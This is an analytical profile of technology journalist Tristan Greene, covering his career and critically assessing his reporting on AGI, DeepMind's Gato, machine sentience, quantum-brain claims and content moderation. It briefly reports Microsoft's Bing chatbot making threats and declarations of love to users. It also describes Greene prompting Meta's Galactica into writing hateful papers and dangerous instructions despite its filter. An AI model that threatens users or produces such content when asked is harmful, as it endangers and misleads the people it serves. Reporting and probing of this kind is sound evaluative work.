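# Tristan Greene: his career in technology journalism, from The Next Web to Cointelegraph and after

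## Who Tristan Greene is and how he has described his work

Tristan Greene is an American technology journalist who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing. He began in 2017 as an intern at The Next Web, a technology news site in Amsterdam, and became managing editor of Neural, its section for AI and deep tech (products based on new science or engineering). He then moved to Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site, and has written for the science news site Live Science since 2025. In May 2022, one of his opinion pieces provoked Nando de Freitas, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, into declaring on Twitter that "The Game is Over!" in the search for human-level AI. Greene reported in a follow-up for The Next Web that de Freitas had called the piece "Someone's opinion article". *‘The Game is Over’* (Cuthbertson, 2022), a news story in The Independent, named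 the outlet that published the piece but not Greene.

### Two terms

The quarrel was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical human-level AI. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s astounding new ‘Gato’ AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI* (2022), Greene defined it as a system that could do and learn whatever a person can, provided it had "the same access". He has mostly emphasized learning. In the follow-up, he proposed testing for general intelligence by whether a system could learn to do new things without prior training. A chess program fails this test because engineers had to train it on chess and would have to train it again before it could play bridge, whereas a person who has never played bridge can learn it from friends in an evening.

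Other people have defined AGI by performance. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, argues that the lack of a concrete definition obscures how far today's specialised systems are from human cognition. It proposes "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" as the standard. To measure this, the team used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human abilities, to split general intelligence into ten domains. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at Google DeepMind also settled on ten areas, but set what looks like a lower standard, requiring a system to match the median human in every one. The researchers acknowledged that existing tests are weak for five of these areas and offered a $200,000 prize pool to outsiders who could help build better ones.

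The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same machine. If a system equaled an educated adult in every domain because its makers had trained it on all of them, it would still not be general by Greene's test. One weakness of his test is that he didn't attach a score or an exam to it in either of the 2022 articles, so two observers could watch the same machine and disagree about whether it had passed. Taken strictly, the test also excludes any system whose abilities come from training, which is nearly all of modern AI.

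A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the opening of a sentence, the model computes a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it has produced whole paragraphs. Training compares the model's predictions with existing text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. According to the science magazine Undark, these models have "billions or trillions" of parameters. Greene's standard example in 2022 was OpenAI's GPT-3, which is the same kind of model as those behind ChatGPT. He is best known for his view that this approach was a dead end on the way to AGI.

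### From the Navy to Neural

Greene served in the US Navy for ten years before he became a journalist, according to Live Science, which has published the fullest biography of him. He was a shipboard engineer and an information systems technician, a job that involves running computer networks and communications. The biography doesn't give the dates of his service or specify whether he went straight from the Navy to The Next Web.

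Greene joined The Next Web as an intern in 2017 and wrote on a range of subjects. The site still lists articles from that first year, including a beginner's directory to cryptocurrency and a short item on Apple's new App Store logo. He "eventually" became managing editor, according to his Live Science biography, which doesn't give a date. He held that post or a similar one by 21 June 2022, when he introduced himself to readers as "an AI journalist and the editor here at Neural".

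That introduction comes from *How to pitch your startup to an AI journalist* (2022), a half-comic advice column in The Next Web for people who wanted him to write about their companies. It is also his most detailed account of his working day. Greene received 25 to 50 pitches a day, mostly from AI startups, and thought most of them were bad. The typical pitch announced that a company had raised money, which did not interest him. He explained that investors want to be persuaded about a company's future, which nobody can know, while a journalist wants to find the most interesting facts about the business. He advised founders to leave out the projections and market research and write something more like the blurb on the back of a book.

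Greene asked instead for one plain sentence on how the company used AI, and made up an example, "we build algorithms that interpret sensor data for waste management facilities". He wrote that the pitches he got were more like his parody of a product that "gives entire cities the power of the human brain". Once or twice a day he gave up on an email halfway through because, after about 350 words, he still could not tell what the product was. He thought a competent AI journalist could tell "super-sciencey-sounding bullshit" from real innovation, and he clearly considered himself one.

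The figures are Greene's impressions of his own inbox, and he was writing to amuse, but the column shows how he saw the job. He distinguished reporters who specialise in AI from the mainstream press, and said his advice applied only to the specialists. He described a specialist as someone who has heard every joke about robots taking over and wants to know what the software does. He also admitted that the headline would do more to bring in readers than the nearly 1,300 words beneath it.

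His last article for The Next Web, *The most mind-blowing Neural stories of 2022*, appeared on 1 January 2023. He picked five stories by his colleague Thomas Macaulay and five of his own, including the exchange with de Freitas, and thanked readers "on behalf of Neural". The article does not read like a farewell, and he wrote of the physics experiments he had been following, "I can't wait for 2023!" He gave no reason in it for leaving, and Live Science gives none either.

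### Cointelegraph, and a disagreement over his title

Greene was writing for Cointelegraph by 5 June 2023 and may have started earlier. The date comes from a list of press coverage that Mahidol University in Thailand keeps for one of its lecturers, Aman Saggu. The list includes Greene's article about Saggu's research on ChatGPT and the prices of AI-related crypto assets.

The end of the job is better documented. On 24 November 2024, Roush (2024) reported in *Greene departing Cointelegraph*, a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News, that Greene would leave the following month "as part of a restructuring". That is the only explanation on record for either of his two moves, and Roush did not say whether the company had cut the post or Greene had chosen to go. The timing is consistent with the listings on Prowly, a database that publicists use to find journalists, which include Cointelegraph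 articles by Greene from around December 2024, one of them about a video game due out on the 18th of that month.

Roush also wrote that Greene had been with the company "since April" but gave no year. A reader in November 2024 would take this to mean April 2024, but Greene already had a byline there in June 2023. He may have contributed from outside before joining the staff, or Roush may have meant April 2023.

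His rank is also in doubt. Roush called him "deputy U.S. news editor" and Prowly lists him as "Deputy News Editor", but Cointelegraph describes him on its article pages as a former staff writer, a more junior position. The descriptions need not conflict, since he could have held both jobs in turn, or the company could use one label for everybody who has left. The deputy editorship is better supported for late 2024, because Roush was writing while Greene still held the job. But Roush may not have been precise about titles. The same notice described Greene's earlier job as "technology reporter at The Next Web" without mentioning Neural, although Greene had been signing himself as Neural's editor two years before.

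### Since 2025

By April 2025 Greene was involved in the Center for AGI Investigations, a project that examines claims about advanced AI. Live Science describes him as a volunteer there, though he runs the Center with one other person.

His articles for Live Science begin in mid-2025. The oldest on his author page is about Starling, a quantum computer that IBM plans to complete in 2029. He has no staff title on that page, which describes him as "a science and technology journalist, independent researcher, and consultant". The biography does not list his consulting clients or the subjects he advises them on.

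### Three author pages

Each of the three outlets has a short description of Greene on his author page, and the three descriptions give rather different impressions of him.

Greene's author page at The Next Web calls him a "futurist" and lists his subjects as human-centred advances in AI, quantum computing, science, physics and "space stuff". It does not use the word "journalist" or mention his naval service, any job title, or Neural, the section he ran. The description probably dates from his years as editor, because it closely matches the remit he gave for Neural in his advice to startups, "human-centric AI advances and futurism". It may have been changed since then, as The Next Web now belongs to a company called Tekpon.

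Cointelegraph lists Greene as a former writer who has covered the human and societal side of new technology since 2017. That period includes his years at The Next Web, so the description presents his cryptocurrency reporting as a continuation of the same work. Cointelegraph also states that he holds no cryptocurrency, a disclosure the other two outlets had less reason to print. A reporter who owns a coin can profit when favourable coverage raises its price.

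Live Science has by far the longest biography of the three, and the only one that mentions the Navy, the internship, the managing editorship and the Center for AGI Investigations. It omits Cointelegraph, skipping from Neural to the present and leaving out at least eighteen months of steady work, most of it more recent than anything else in his career history. Nobody has explained the gap, which could be due to limited space or to what an editor thought relevant for a science site. The biography lists quantum computing before AI among his subjects, which is accurate, since 18 of the 23 articles on the page are labeled "quantum" and one is labeled "artificial intelligence".

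The three descriptions are not good evidence that Greene's view of himself changed from futurist to chronicler of technology's human side to researcher. All three are unsigned and in the third person. An outlet can rewrite such a text at any time, and may well do so after the writer has left, as when somebody added the word "former" to the Cointelegraph page. Greene's signed articles are a safer guide to what he called himself at a given time. In June 2022, he called himself an AI journalist in an article for the outlet whose author page describes him as a futurist.

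## What he covered at The Next Web and Neural

Neural published news, opinion and running series. Greene wrote for it alongside Thomas Macaulay, and The Next Web listed their work with articles from The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. In one series, "Codifying Humanity", Greene examined attempts to build human-level AI. He usually mixed news and opinion. A typical article opens with a new paper or product and then judges it, though his verdict is often already in the headline.

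It is uncertain when The Next Web started its Neural section. Greene's headlines from about 2020 include "Neural's guide to the glorious future of AI". In December 2022 he introduced Neural's annual predictions as the sixth set, which would date the first to the end of 2017, but the predictions may be older than the section.

The Next Web's listing, *All Articles By Tristan Greene*, runs to at least 182 pages of ten items each. That suggests he wrote roughly 1,800 articles between mid-2017 and 1 January 2023, or about six a week, though the true figure may be higher. At that pace he would have had little time for interviews, and he often worked from a paper, a press release or a company's announcement.

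One page of the list of his articles, from 2017, has three on cryptocurrency and others on an email app, Ford's driverless cars and Donald Trump's retweets. Of his last ten articles for The Next Web, five are about AI, three about quantum technology or physics, one about nuclear batteries for spacecraft and one about glasses that don't fog up. He wrote about AI from the start, though. One 2017 headline is "AI can determine our motivations using a simple camera", the kind of claim he later attacked.

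### Inflated claims

In The Next Web's *How to tell the difference between AI and BS* (2020), Greene wrote that AI was as important as electricity but also, cryptocurrency aside, the most overhyped technology in history. He proposed testing a product by finding out what problem it is meant to solve, then asking whether moving data around could solve it. Sorting Netflix subscribers' viewing records passes this test, but he argued that software for picking the best job candidate does not, because there is no formula for the perfect employee. Such software either looks for people who resemble past successes, and so repeats any past bias, or relies on "emotion detection", which he considered quackery.

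He applied the test most carefully to crime. He wrote that a program can estimate what share of former prisoners will reoffend, but would need "magical psychic powers" to pick out which ones. That is true if the program has to be certain, but a risk score is a probability, like the ones car insurers use, and can still be useful. His better objection is to predictive policing software, which forecasts crime from arrest records. Those records cover only the cases where the police caught someone. If officers patrol one district more heavily, they will make more arrests there, so the software will forecast more crime there and officers will be sent back.

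Other parts of the article have aged badly. Greene wrote that AI "cannot do anything a human can't", but also that people would need thousands of years to sort one day's data from Spotify or Netflix. He thought "level 5" self-driving cars, which can drive anywhere a person can, were no closer than they had been in 2014. Waymo, Google's sister company, had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area a month earlier, though its cars kept to a limited area. He also said that AI could not explain why a crime against a child might deserve a harsher punishment than one against an adult, which any current chatbot will do on request.

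Greene called a brain-scan study a sham in his 2022 article for The Next Web, *Scientists say AI can tell your politics from a brain scan*. Researchers from three American universities had scanned the brains of 174 students for an hour and a half each, during eight tasks and at rest. Their program then labeled each student liberal or conservative, and was correct about 70% of the time.

Two of his objections are sound. The program had to choose one of two labels, so it could not recognise anyone who was neither, and the students had decided for themselves what the labels meant. But his main argument, which was statistical, was wrong. He compared the program to flipping a coin, and wrote that if he secretly replaced the scans with *Rick and Morty* memes it would still assign labels. It would, but those labels would be right only as often as chance allows. If the students were evenly split,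 coin flips would get about 87 of the 174 right and seldom more than 100, while the program's 70% is about 122. That gap is too big to be luck, provided the researchers tested the program on students whose scans it had not been trained on. Greene suspected that it would do worse on new people, but didn't report how they had tested it.

He also missed a better objection. By his own account, the vast majority of the students called themselves liberal. If 75% did, a program that always answered "liberal" would be right 75% of the time without using the scans, so 50% is the wrong benchmark unless the researchers corrected for the imbalance. He applied the phrase "borderline quackery" to a passage where the researchers wrote that the direction of causality "remains unclear". He read the passage as suggesting that people may not choose their politics, which was only one of the possibilities they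 raised.

### Data workers and content moderation

Greene was more trusting in The Next Web's *Big tech’s AI runs on datasets labeled by marginalized people* (2019). He explained that an image-recognition system learns to identify stop signs from pictures in which people have drawn boxes around them, and that much of this labeling is done by poor people in Africa and Southeast Asia. Some crowd-sourcing companies paid them as little as a dollar an hour. He contrasted these companies with Samasource, which supplied Facebook, Microsoft and Google and, he said, guaranteed its workers a local living wage.

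He interviewed only Samasource's vice president of engineering, quoted no workers and gave no figure for their pay. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that the company, by then called Sama, had paid Kenyans on an OpenAI contract less than two dollars an hour, not far above the rate Greene had condemned. He was right about the industry as a whole. Okolo and Tano (2024) described low pay, limited benefits and long hours among data labelers in Africa in *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market*. Wilkins, writing for the website Futurism, relayed a report by the news agency AFP that a subsidiary of Scale AI, another labeling company, paid about one cent for tasks that could take hours.

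Greene returned to his usual scepticism in The Next Web's *Codifying humanity* (2021). Meta had announced a "few-shot learner", a moderation system that can learn a new rule from a handful of examples, and had called it a step toward "more intelligent, generalized AI systems". Greene found the research fascinating but the claim laughable. He argued that social networks had grown too large for people to moderate, but that Meta's system would "just fail more efficiently", because no AI could replace human moderators until it understood language and social life as well as people do.

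He gave no error rates, but others found plenty of errors. Techdirt's *Facebook AI Moderation Continues To Suck Because Moderation At Scale Is Impossible* quoted internal Facebook documents that described the company's tools mistaking a cockfight for a car crash and livestreamed mass shootings for paintball. Four years later, Bloomberg's *AI Is Replacing Online Moderators, But It’s Bad at the Job* (2025), which ran on Bloomberg Law, still reported poor results. Willner (2026), who has worked on moderation for nearly twenty years and co-founded a company that sells AI for it, takes the other side in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*. He thinks the hardest part is interpreting policy, not handling the volume of posts. These sources don't settle whether good moderation requires human-level AI, which Greene asserted without argument.

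### The Google News experiment

In June 2021, while writing for Neural, Greene searched Google News for articles about AI and queer people and found a disproportionate number of his own, most of them on other subjects. He wrote in The Next Web (2021) that his article on AI in the cannabis industry came up for "AI queer" but not for "AI cannabis". He concluded that Google's software was matching searches to the words "queer" and "pronouns" in his author profile. This bothered him because his articles on physics and Facebook were displacing relevant reporting during Pride month.

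He then changed the profile to see what would happen. By November he could make his stories appear under chosen searches, and he warned in The Next Web (2021) that someone could use the same trick to bury queer journalism under articles from far-right sites. In a January update, after failing to get Google to link him with Spider-Man and AI, he called himself "quantum computing Spiderman". He summed up eight months of these experiments in The Next Web's *It’s terrifyingly easy for reporters to exploit Google’s News algorithms* (2022), where he stressed that he could not program and had needed to change only one word on a web page.

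One reporter's profile on one site is weak evidence about a service with almost 300 million users, and only Google could confirm the cause. But the cannabis example is hard to explain if the software was ranking articles by their content. Greene also changed the suspected cause and saw the results change, a stronger test than he gave most of his claims. Later reporting supports his general point that people can manipulate the rankings, though by a different method. Cox (2024) found in *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* that the service promoted sites that used AI to copy other outlets' work, and called its ranking system "apparently gameable".

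### Machine sentience

In The Next Web's *Who gets to decide if an AI is alive?*, Greene covered a disagreement among prominent researchers. In February 2022 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had tweeted that large neural networks may be "slightly conscious". Yann LeCun of Meta replied "Nope", because he thought consciousness would need an architecture that no current network had. Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner, thought that even fake sentience should count, since "faking it is having it".

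Greene ended the article by asking for a version of the Turing test that would detect consciousness in modern AI. In the original test, a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Greene allowed that sentience in computer code might be impossible and that AGI, or human-level machine intelligence, might be the most anyone could hope for, so he did not think a human-level machine would have to be conscious.

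That June, a Google developer decided that LaMDA, a chatbot built on an LLM, had become sentient. Greene responded in The Next Web with *The 3 things an AI must demonstrate to be considered sentient* (2022), which dismissed the "is it alive?" coverage as nonsense. Any list of criteria faces the problem behind Pearl's remark, which is that an LLM learns from human writing and so can say what a conscious person would say. Researchers disagree about whether that counts as evidence of sentience. Without an agreed test, it is hard to justify either a confident no about LaMDA or the developer's yes.

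### Quantum brains

Greene was much less demanding about physics. His 2022 Next Web article *European MRI study provides experimental evidence indicating our brains are quantum* describes an experiment by Christian Kerskens of Trinity College Dublin and David López Pérez of the Polish Academy of Sciences. They were looking for entanglement, a link between particles that makes measurements on them agree more closely than any ordinary shared cause could explain.

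Kerskens explained the design in Trinity College Dublin's press release *Our brains use quantum computation* (2022). The researchers took a known quantum system, the spins of protons in the brain's water, and looked for signs that brain activity had entangled the spins, which would mean that brain activity was quantum too. They set an MRI scanner to suppress most of its usual signal and found bursts resembling the brain's electrical response to a heartbeat, which MRI does not normally detect. According to Salon's *Is the brain a quantum computer?* (2022), which Greene cited, they scanned 40 people, and the signal disappeared in the few who fell asleep. Kerskens made his conclusion conditional on entanglement being "the only possible explanation".

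Greene began by writing that there had been no evidence for a quantum brain "until now". Later he conceded that the team had not demonstrated quantum phenomena in the brain, and he called his thoughts on what the findings meant for AI "wild speculation". He also wrote that it was not controversial to think consciousness might emerge from entanglement, although Salon had reported that most neuroscientists and physicists believe otherwise. Like Salon, he described the entanglement as between brain and heart, whereas Kerskens had claimed that protons within the brain were entangled.

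The most detailed criticism came from Warren (2023), in *Comment on*, a response in the journal that had published the study. Warren, a magnetic resonance specialist at Duke University, argued that ordinary physics can produce this type of signal. At body temperature, the magnetic energy that aligns a proton in the scanner is only about 2 × 10⁻⁵ of the thermal energy that disturbs it. Effects that depend on pairs of protons are smaller still, so physicists used to ignore them. But a brain has about 10²⁶ protons, so it has around 10⁵² pairs, and together these can produce a detectable signal without entanglement.

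Warren also argued that the protons could not have been entangled. Particles are not entangled if their joint state is an average of states in which each particle has its own separate description. He cited a proof that every state close enough to complete randomness is such an average. Pairs of coupled spins are close enough at any temperature above about 0.01 kelvin, and the human body is at about 310 kelvin. He added that the paper omitted settings that anyone repeating the experiment would need. No one knows the fine structure of living brain tissue well enough to calculate the signal exactly, so the researchers' failure to simulate it was not evidence of quantum effects.

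In *Reply to Comment on* (2023), the researchers wrote that the pair effects Warren described had "certainly not" produced their signal. *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, a defence of quantum theories, also objects that Warren offered no classical account of the signal. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a review (2026), lists movement and pulsing blood among the possible causes and calls the signals "intriguing anomalies". According to The Debrief's *Scientists investigate quantum consciousness but the brain may still defy physics* (2026), the dispute remains unresolved and no independent team has replicated the result.

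Greene quoted nobody from outside the team. He could not have cited Warren, who submitted his comment eleven days after the article appeared, but he could have called another physicist. Six months earlier he had complained about the "tiny bit of data" in a study of 174 people and about a program whose workings nobody could explain. The MRI study had 40 subjects, and Kerskens told Salon that it did not explain how a quantum brain could work. Greene mentioned neither point. The finding would also have helped his case against the prevailing approach to AGI. He wrote that if it held up, researchers who expect ordinary computing to produce consciousness might wait "until the end of time".

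### Predictions for 2023

In *What to expect from AI in 2023* (2022), Greene published three predictions for The Next Web, all from executives of companies with a stake in AI. Alexander Hagerup of Vic.ai expected software to move from helping people with their work to doing it for them, perhaps twice as fast if a recession came. The United States avoided a recession in 2023, and software that works unattended spread mostly in later years. Jonathan Taylor of Zoovu expected European privacy law to push companies toward AI that deals with shoppers "directly and transparently", which is too vague to check. Gabriel Mecklenburg of Hinge Health made more of a demand than a prediction, arguing that motion-tracking apps must work on cheap phones and for people of every body shape and skin color.

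Others made firmer forecasts at the time. In RTInsights' *Artificial Intelligence Will Continue to Make Its Mark in 2023*, Russ Altman of Stanford University expected a "shocking rollout" of AI that was not ready for use. In February 2023 Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations with its new Bing chatbot, because long ones had led to threats and declarations of love.

Greene had made a few predictions in 2019, but this time he offered only that "the human spirit will endure", a claim that nothing in 2023 could have disproved. As evidence, he noted that there were still journalists and artists six years after people began telling them to learn to code. He mentioned ChatGPT, then a month old, only in passing. His casual remark in the introduction that 2023 would be "both bigger and weirder" than the year before was more accurate.

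## The 2022 disputes over DeepMind's Gato and Meta's Galactica

Greene had made bolder predictions earlier in 2022. In May he wrote that AGI probably wouldn't arrive in his readers' lifetimes, and in June he gave a rough date for its arrival. He was reacting to Gato, an AI system that DeepMind presented that May as a "generalist agent".

### What Gato could do

DeepMind trained Gato, a single neural network, on 604 tasks. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) reports that Gato could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm, all with the same parameters. The team kept the model to about 1.2 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, so that it could control a robot in real time.

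Gato worked much like an LLM. Software converted its inputs and outputs (words, small squares of an image, button presses, the positions of a robot's joints) into one long sequence of numbers called tokens, and Gato predicted the next one. In a game, the software turned the predicted tokens into a button press, added the game's next screen to the sequence and had Gato predict again. Most of the training data consisted of recordings of specialist AI programs performing tasks, so Gato learned mainly by imitation.

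Gato's results were uneven. It scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where 0 was random play and 100 was the performance of the specialist it had imitated. It matched or beat the average person at 23 Atari games, but a version trained on Atari alone did so at 44. It stacked unfamiliar blocks about as well as a program built only for stacking. One of its captions was "Man biting a kite while standing on a construction site", and Reed and colleagues admitted that its conversation was often "superficial or factually incorrect".

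### "600 different games"

Greene began his 13 May article for The Next Web by likening Gato to GPT-3. He thought DeepMind had taken something close to an LLM and made it an "illusionist" with more than 600 tricks. He quoted Mike Cook of the research collective Knives and Paintbrushes, who had told TechCrunch that writing text and controlling a robot look like very different skills only to an outsider. Cook said that for the software, the difference was fairly similar to the one between English and Python code, which GPT-3 already handled. Cook added that Gato couldn't easily learn another ten or fifty tasks.

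Greene then argued that neither DeepMind in more than a decade nor OpenAI since 2015 had solved the first problem on the way to AGI, "building an AI that can learn new things without training". He therefore likened Gato to a console that stores 600 games, not a game you can play 600 ways. He called the approach a dead end for AGI, however much money it might make.

Gato does resemble GPT-3, as its makers pointed out. The console is a worse comparison. Greene explained it by calling Gato "a bunch of pre-trained, narrow models bundled neatly", but a console stores its games separately, and Gato used one set of parameters for everything. The team also tested whether training on some tasks helped with others, and only one of the four results fits Greene's comparison. They held back four tasks, then trained a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of examples of each. On two of them, swinging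 up a pole on a cart and a simulated assembly job, the version that had already seen all the other data learned best. On a third, set in a simulated 3D world, even earlier training on only pictures and text helped. The result that fits is from the fourth task, Atari boxing, where a network with no earlier training did best.

Greene did not rule out AGI, writing that he wouldn't say "never" because it was "one of science's only cursed words". Cuthbertson wrongly reported in The Independent that the article had claimed "humans will never achieve AGI". The mistake was easy to make because Greene's headline contains those words, but there they follow "makes me fear".

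### De Freitas and Marcus reply

De Freitas had overseen the Gato project from the start. In his "Game is Over" reply of 14 May, he declared "It's all about scale now!" but also listed the work involved. Researchers had to make the models "bigger, safer, compute efficient, faster at sampling, smarter memory", and give them more modalities (kinds of input, such as images or sound) and "INNOVATIVE DATA". He wrote that solving these problems would deliver AGI, and gave the example of S4, a method that helps networks handle long sequences. He added that "Philosophy about symbols" was not needed.

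De Freitas set no date. When the researcher Alex Dimakis asked him how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, he answered "Far still". Cuthbertson reported this answer under a headline that had DeepMind "on verge of achieving human-level AI". Greene's follow-up for The Next Web also opened with humanity "on the verge" of solving AGI, so both the headline and Greene's opening exaggerated de Freitas's position.

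Gary Marcus responded to the remark about symbols. A cognitive scientist, he had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbols and rules for combining them, as in algebra, as well as networks trained on data. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, he pointed to errors that persisted even after models had become enormously larger. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, could paint an astronaut on a horse but struggled with "a red cube on top of a blue cube". Critics had described such failures in 1988, and Marcus saw no reason to expect that success on some problems would carry over to the rest.

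Marcus was fairer to de Freitas than Greene was. He called the position "Scaling-Uber-Alles" but immediately conceded that the name was not entirely fair, since de Freitas knew that size alone wouldn't be enough. He also accepted that scaling might work. His strongest support came from Murray Shanahan, a DeepMind researcher who had seen "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would produce human-level generalisation.

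Greene's follow-up relied heavily on Marcus. He added that Gato, DALL-E and GPT-3 all gave inconsistent results and needed filters to control their biases, and that such a machine was "no more intelligent than a toaster". Because the systems were so good, he now feared AGI was "decades more away — centuries, perhaps". In a June essay for Undark he explained that people had once thought only an AGI could have many of Gato's abilities, so each success of ordinary AI made the real goal look harder. But the same history supports the opposite conclusion, that general intelligence may require less than people thought if ordinary methods keep doing what supposedly required it.

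In between, he had published another essay in The Next Web, *Why the heck does big tech think human-level AI will emerge* (2022), which compared scaling to the old idea that a monkey hitting keys forever will eventually type Shakespeare. The analogy is poor because the monkey never improves, while training corrects a network after every batch of errors. He made a stronger point when he complained that nobody had the authority or an agreed test to declare that AGI had arrived. He also wrote that "we can be 99% certain" human intelligence came from quantum effects, and suggested that ordinary computers might therefore never match it. He was right in the sense that all chemistry depends on quantum physics, but the transistors in ordinary computers depend on it too.

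Greene gave his clearest forecast in the Undark essay, where he guessed that humanity would "knock on AGI's door" around the early-to-mid 2100s, after finding an entirely new approach to machine learning. He acknowledged that de Freitas and his allies also expected to need new algorithms, and he hoped DeepMind would prove him wrong. One reader commented that 2030 was not out of the question.

### Learning with and without training

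Much of Greene's case depends on the words "without training". A model can pick up a new task in two ways. Engineers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples and changing its parameters. Or a user can put instructions and a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern with its parameters unchanged.

GPT-3 could already learn new things without training, at least in one form. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports tests in which the model typically got between 10 and 100 examples in its prompt and no further training. It performed better with the examples than without them, and larger models gained more from them than smaller ones. Greene did not mention this ability in any of his essays on Gato, although GPT-3 was his main example of a system that couldn't learn this way.

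He was right about Gato itself. Reed and colleagues had wanted to teach it new tasks by putting a demonstration in the prompt, but it could process only 1,024 tokens at a time. A single image could use more than a hundred, so the prompt often held only a few moments of the demonstration, and in early tests the prompts made no significant difference. The team fine-tuned it instead. Its robot training had only covered putting a red block on a blue one. To teach it to put blue on green, they recorded 500 demonstrations in two hours and 45 minutes. It then succeeded 60% of the time, while a network without Gato's earlier training succeeded once in 200 attempts. DeepMind's later robot system *RoboCat* (2023), trained by much the same procedure, still needed 100 to 1,000 demonstrations for each new task.

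The Gato team, however, attributed the limit to the network's design, which compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the sequence roughly quadruples the computation. They expected newer designs to handle longer sequences, and de Freitas was referring to this problem when he mentioned memory and S4. The team had already identified this engineering limit, which Greene took for a dead end.

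Part of his objection still holds. A person who learns bridge from friends still knows it the next week, but a model that learns a game from a prompt has the same parameters afterwards and will need the rules again unless other software saves them. People also learn from far less material. In *Scaling False Peaks*, another sceptical reply to de Freitas, Henney (2022) estimated that a person reads and hears about a billion words in a lifetime, a tiny fraction of what GPT-3 was trained on. Henney called Gato a possible "false summit", a peak that hides how far there is still to climb.

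### The forecast in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

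The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half.

The other important evidence is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 and said he had discovered it "working with Claude", the company's LLM-based AI (Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as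 correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's account of Claude's months of repeated work under expert guidance. Quanta contrasted this with the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI had released in October, most of which its model had produced from a single prompt.

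This is very hard to reconcile with what Greene wrote in 2022. He called deep learning models "librarians" that were only as good as their training libraries, and no library contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had also written that GPT-3 and Gato were no more viable as starting points for AGI than Siri or Alexa, but systems descended from GPT-3's design now do work that takes skilled people days.

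None of this proves that AGI has arrived. METR also tried tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review. When models designed evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, and the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. A time horizon also doesn't measure whether a model retains what it learns, which matters most for Greene's test. His date can't be shown to be wrong before AGI exists, but it now seems unlikely to be right. Anyone who still holds to it has to explain why progress this fast would stall for more than seventy years.

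The gains did not come from size alone. Newsroom America attributed the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. This is harder to apply where nobody can check the answer quickly, which would explain the weaker results on judgment. Marcus, in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, claimed victory over the idea that scaling would be enough to reach AGI. That is fair as a verdict on the slogan, but he had conceded in 2022 that de Freitas meant more than size. Reinforcement learning is also not the entirely new approach Greene was waiting for, because DeepMind had used it to train the specialists that Gato imitated, and the Gato team noted that they could have trained Gato with it too.

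De Freitas's remark about symbols has also held up well. He called them "tools in the world" that big networks have no trouble creating and manipulating, and 17 million lines of Lean are a very large example of this. Marcus could fairly reply that classical, rule-based software checked those lines.

### Galactica

Greene's other dispute of 2022 was with Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. On 15 November Meta released a public demo of Galactica, an LLM trained on 48 million scientific articles, and advertised it as a research aid. Galactica could write a literature review, an encyclopedia entry or a whole paper on almost any subject.

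Greene asked Galactica for material no scientist would want, and it produced fluent papers and encyclopedia entries in favour of self-harm and of hatred toward several minorities, as well as instructions that were both dangerous and wrong. He posted a list on Twitter on 17 November with the comment "LLMs are garbage fires". The next day, LeCun told him that he obviously hadn't read the Galactica paper and referred him to its section on toxicity and bias.

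That section does not answer Greene's complaint. For *Galactica* (2022), Meta's researchers had the model continue each of 5,000 sampled prompts for 20 tokens, and a second program scored the results for toxicity. Galactica's text was much less toxic than that of other models, and it also did better on a test of truthfulness. The toxicity scores are averages over short passages, whereas Greene had shown what a user could get by asking for a full article on a hateful theme. A model can have a low average toxicity score and still write such an article when asked.

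Greene overreached when he used Galactica's outputs as evidence about its training data. LeCun had said the data was scientific, and Greene replied with screenshots, but an LLM can combine words into claims that appear nowhere in its sources. Greene also wrote that there were no protections, although he had noticed that the demo wouldn't handle the term AIDS. According to Vice, the computer scientist Willie Agnew noted that searches for "queer theory" and "racism" returned nothing either. Meta apparently did have a filter, which blocked legitimate research topics and let the hateful papers through.

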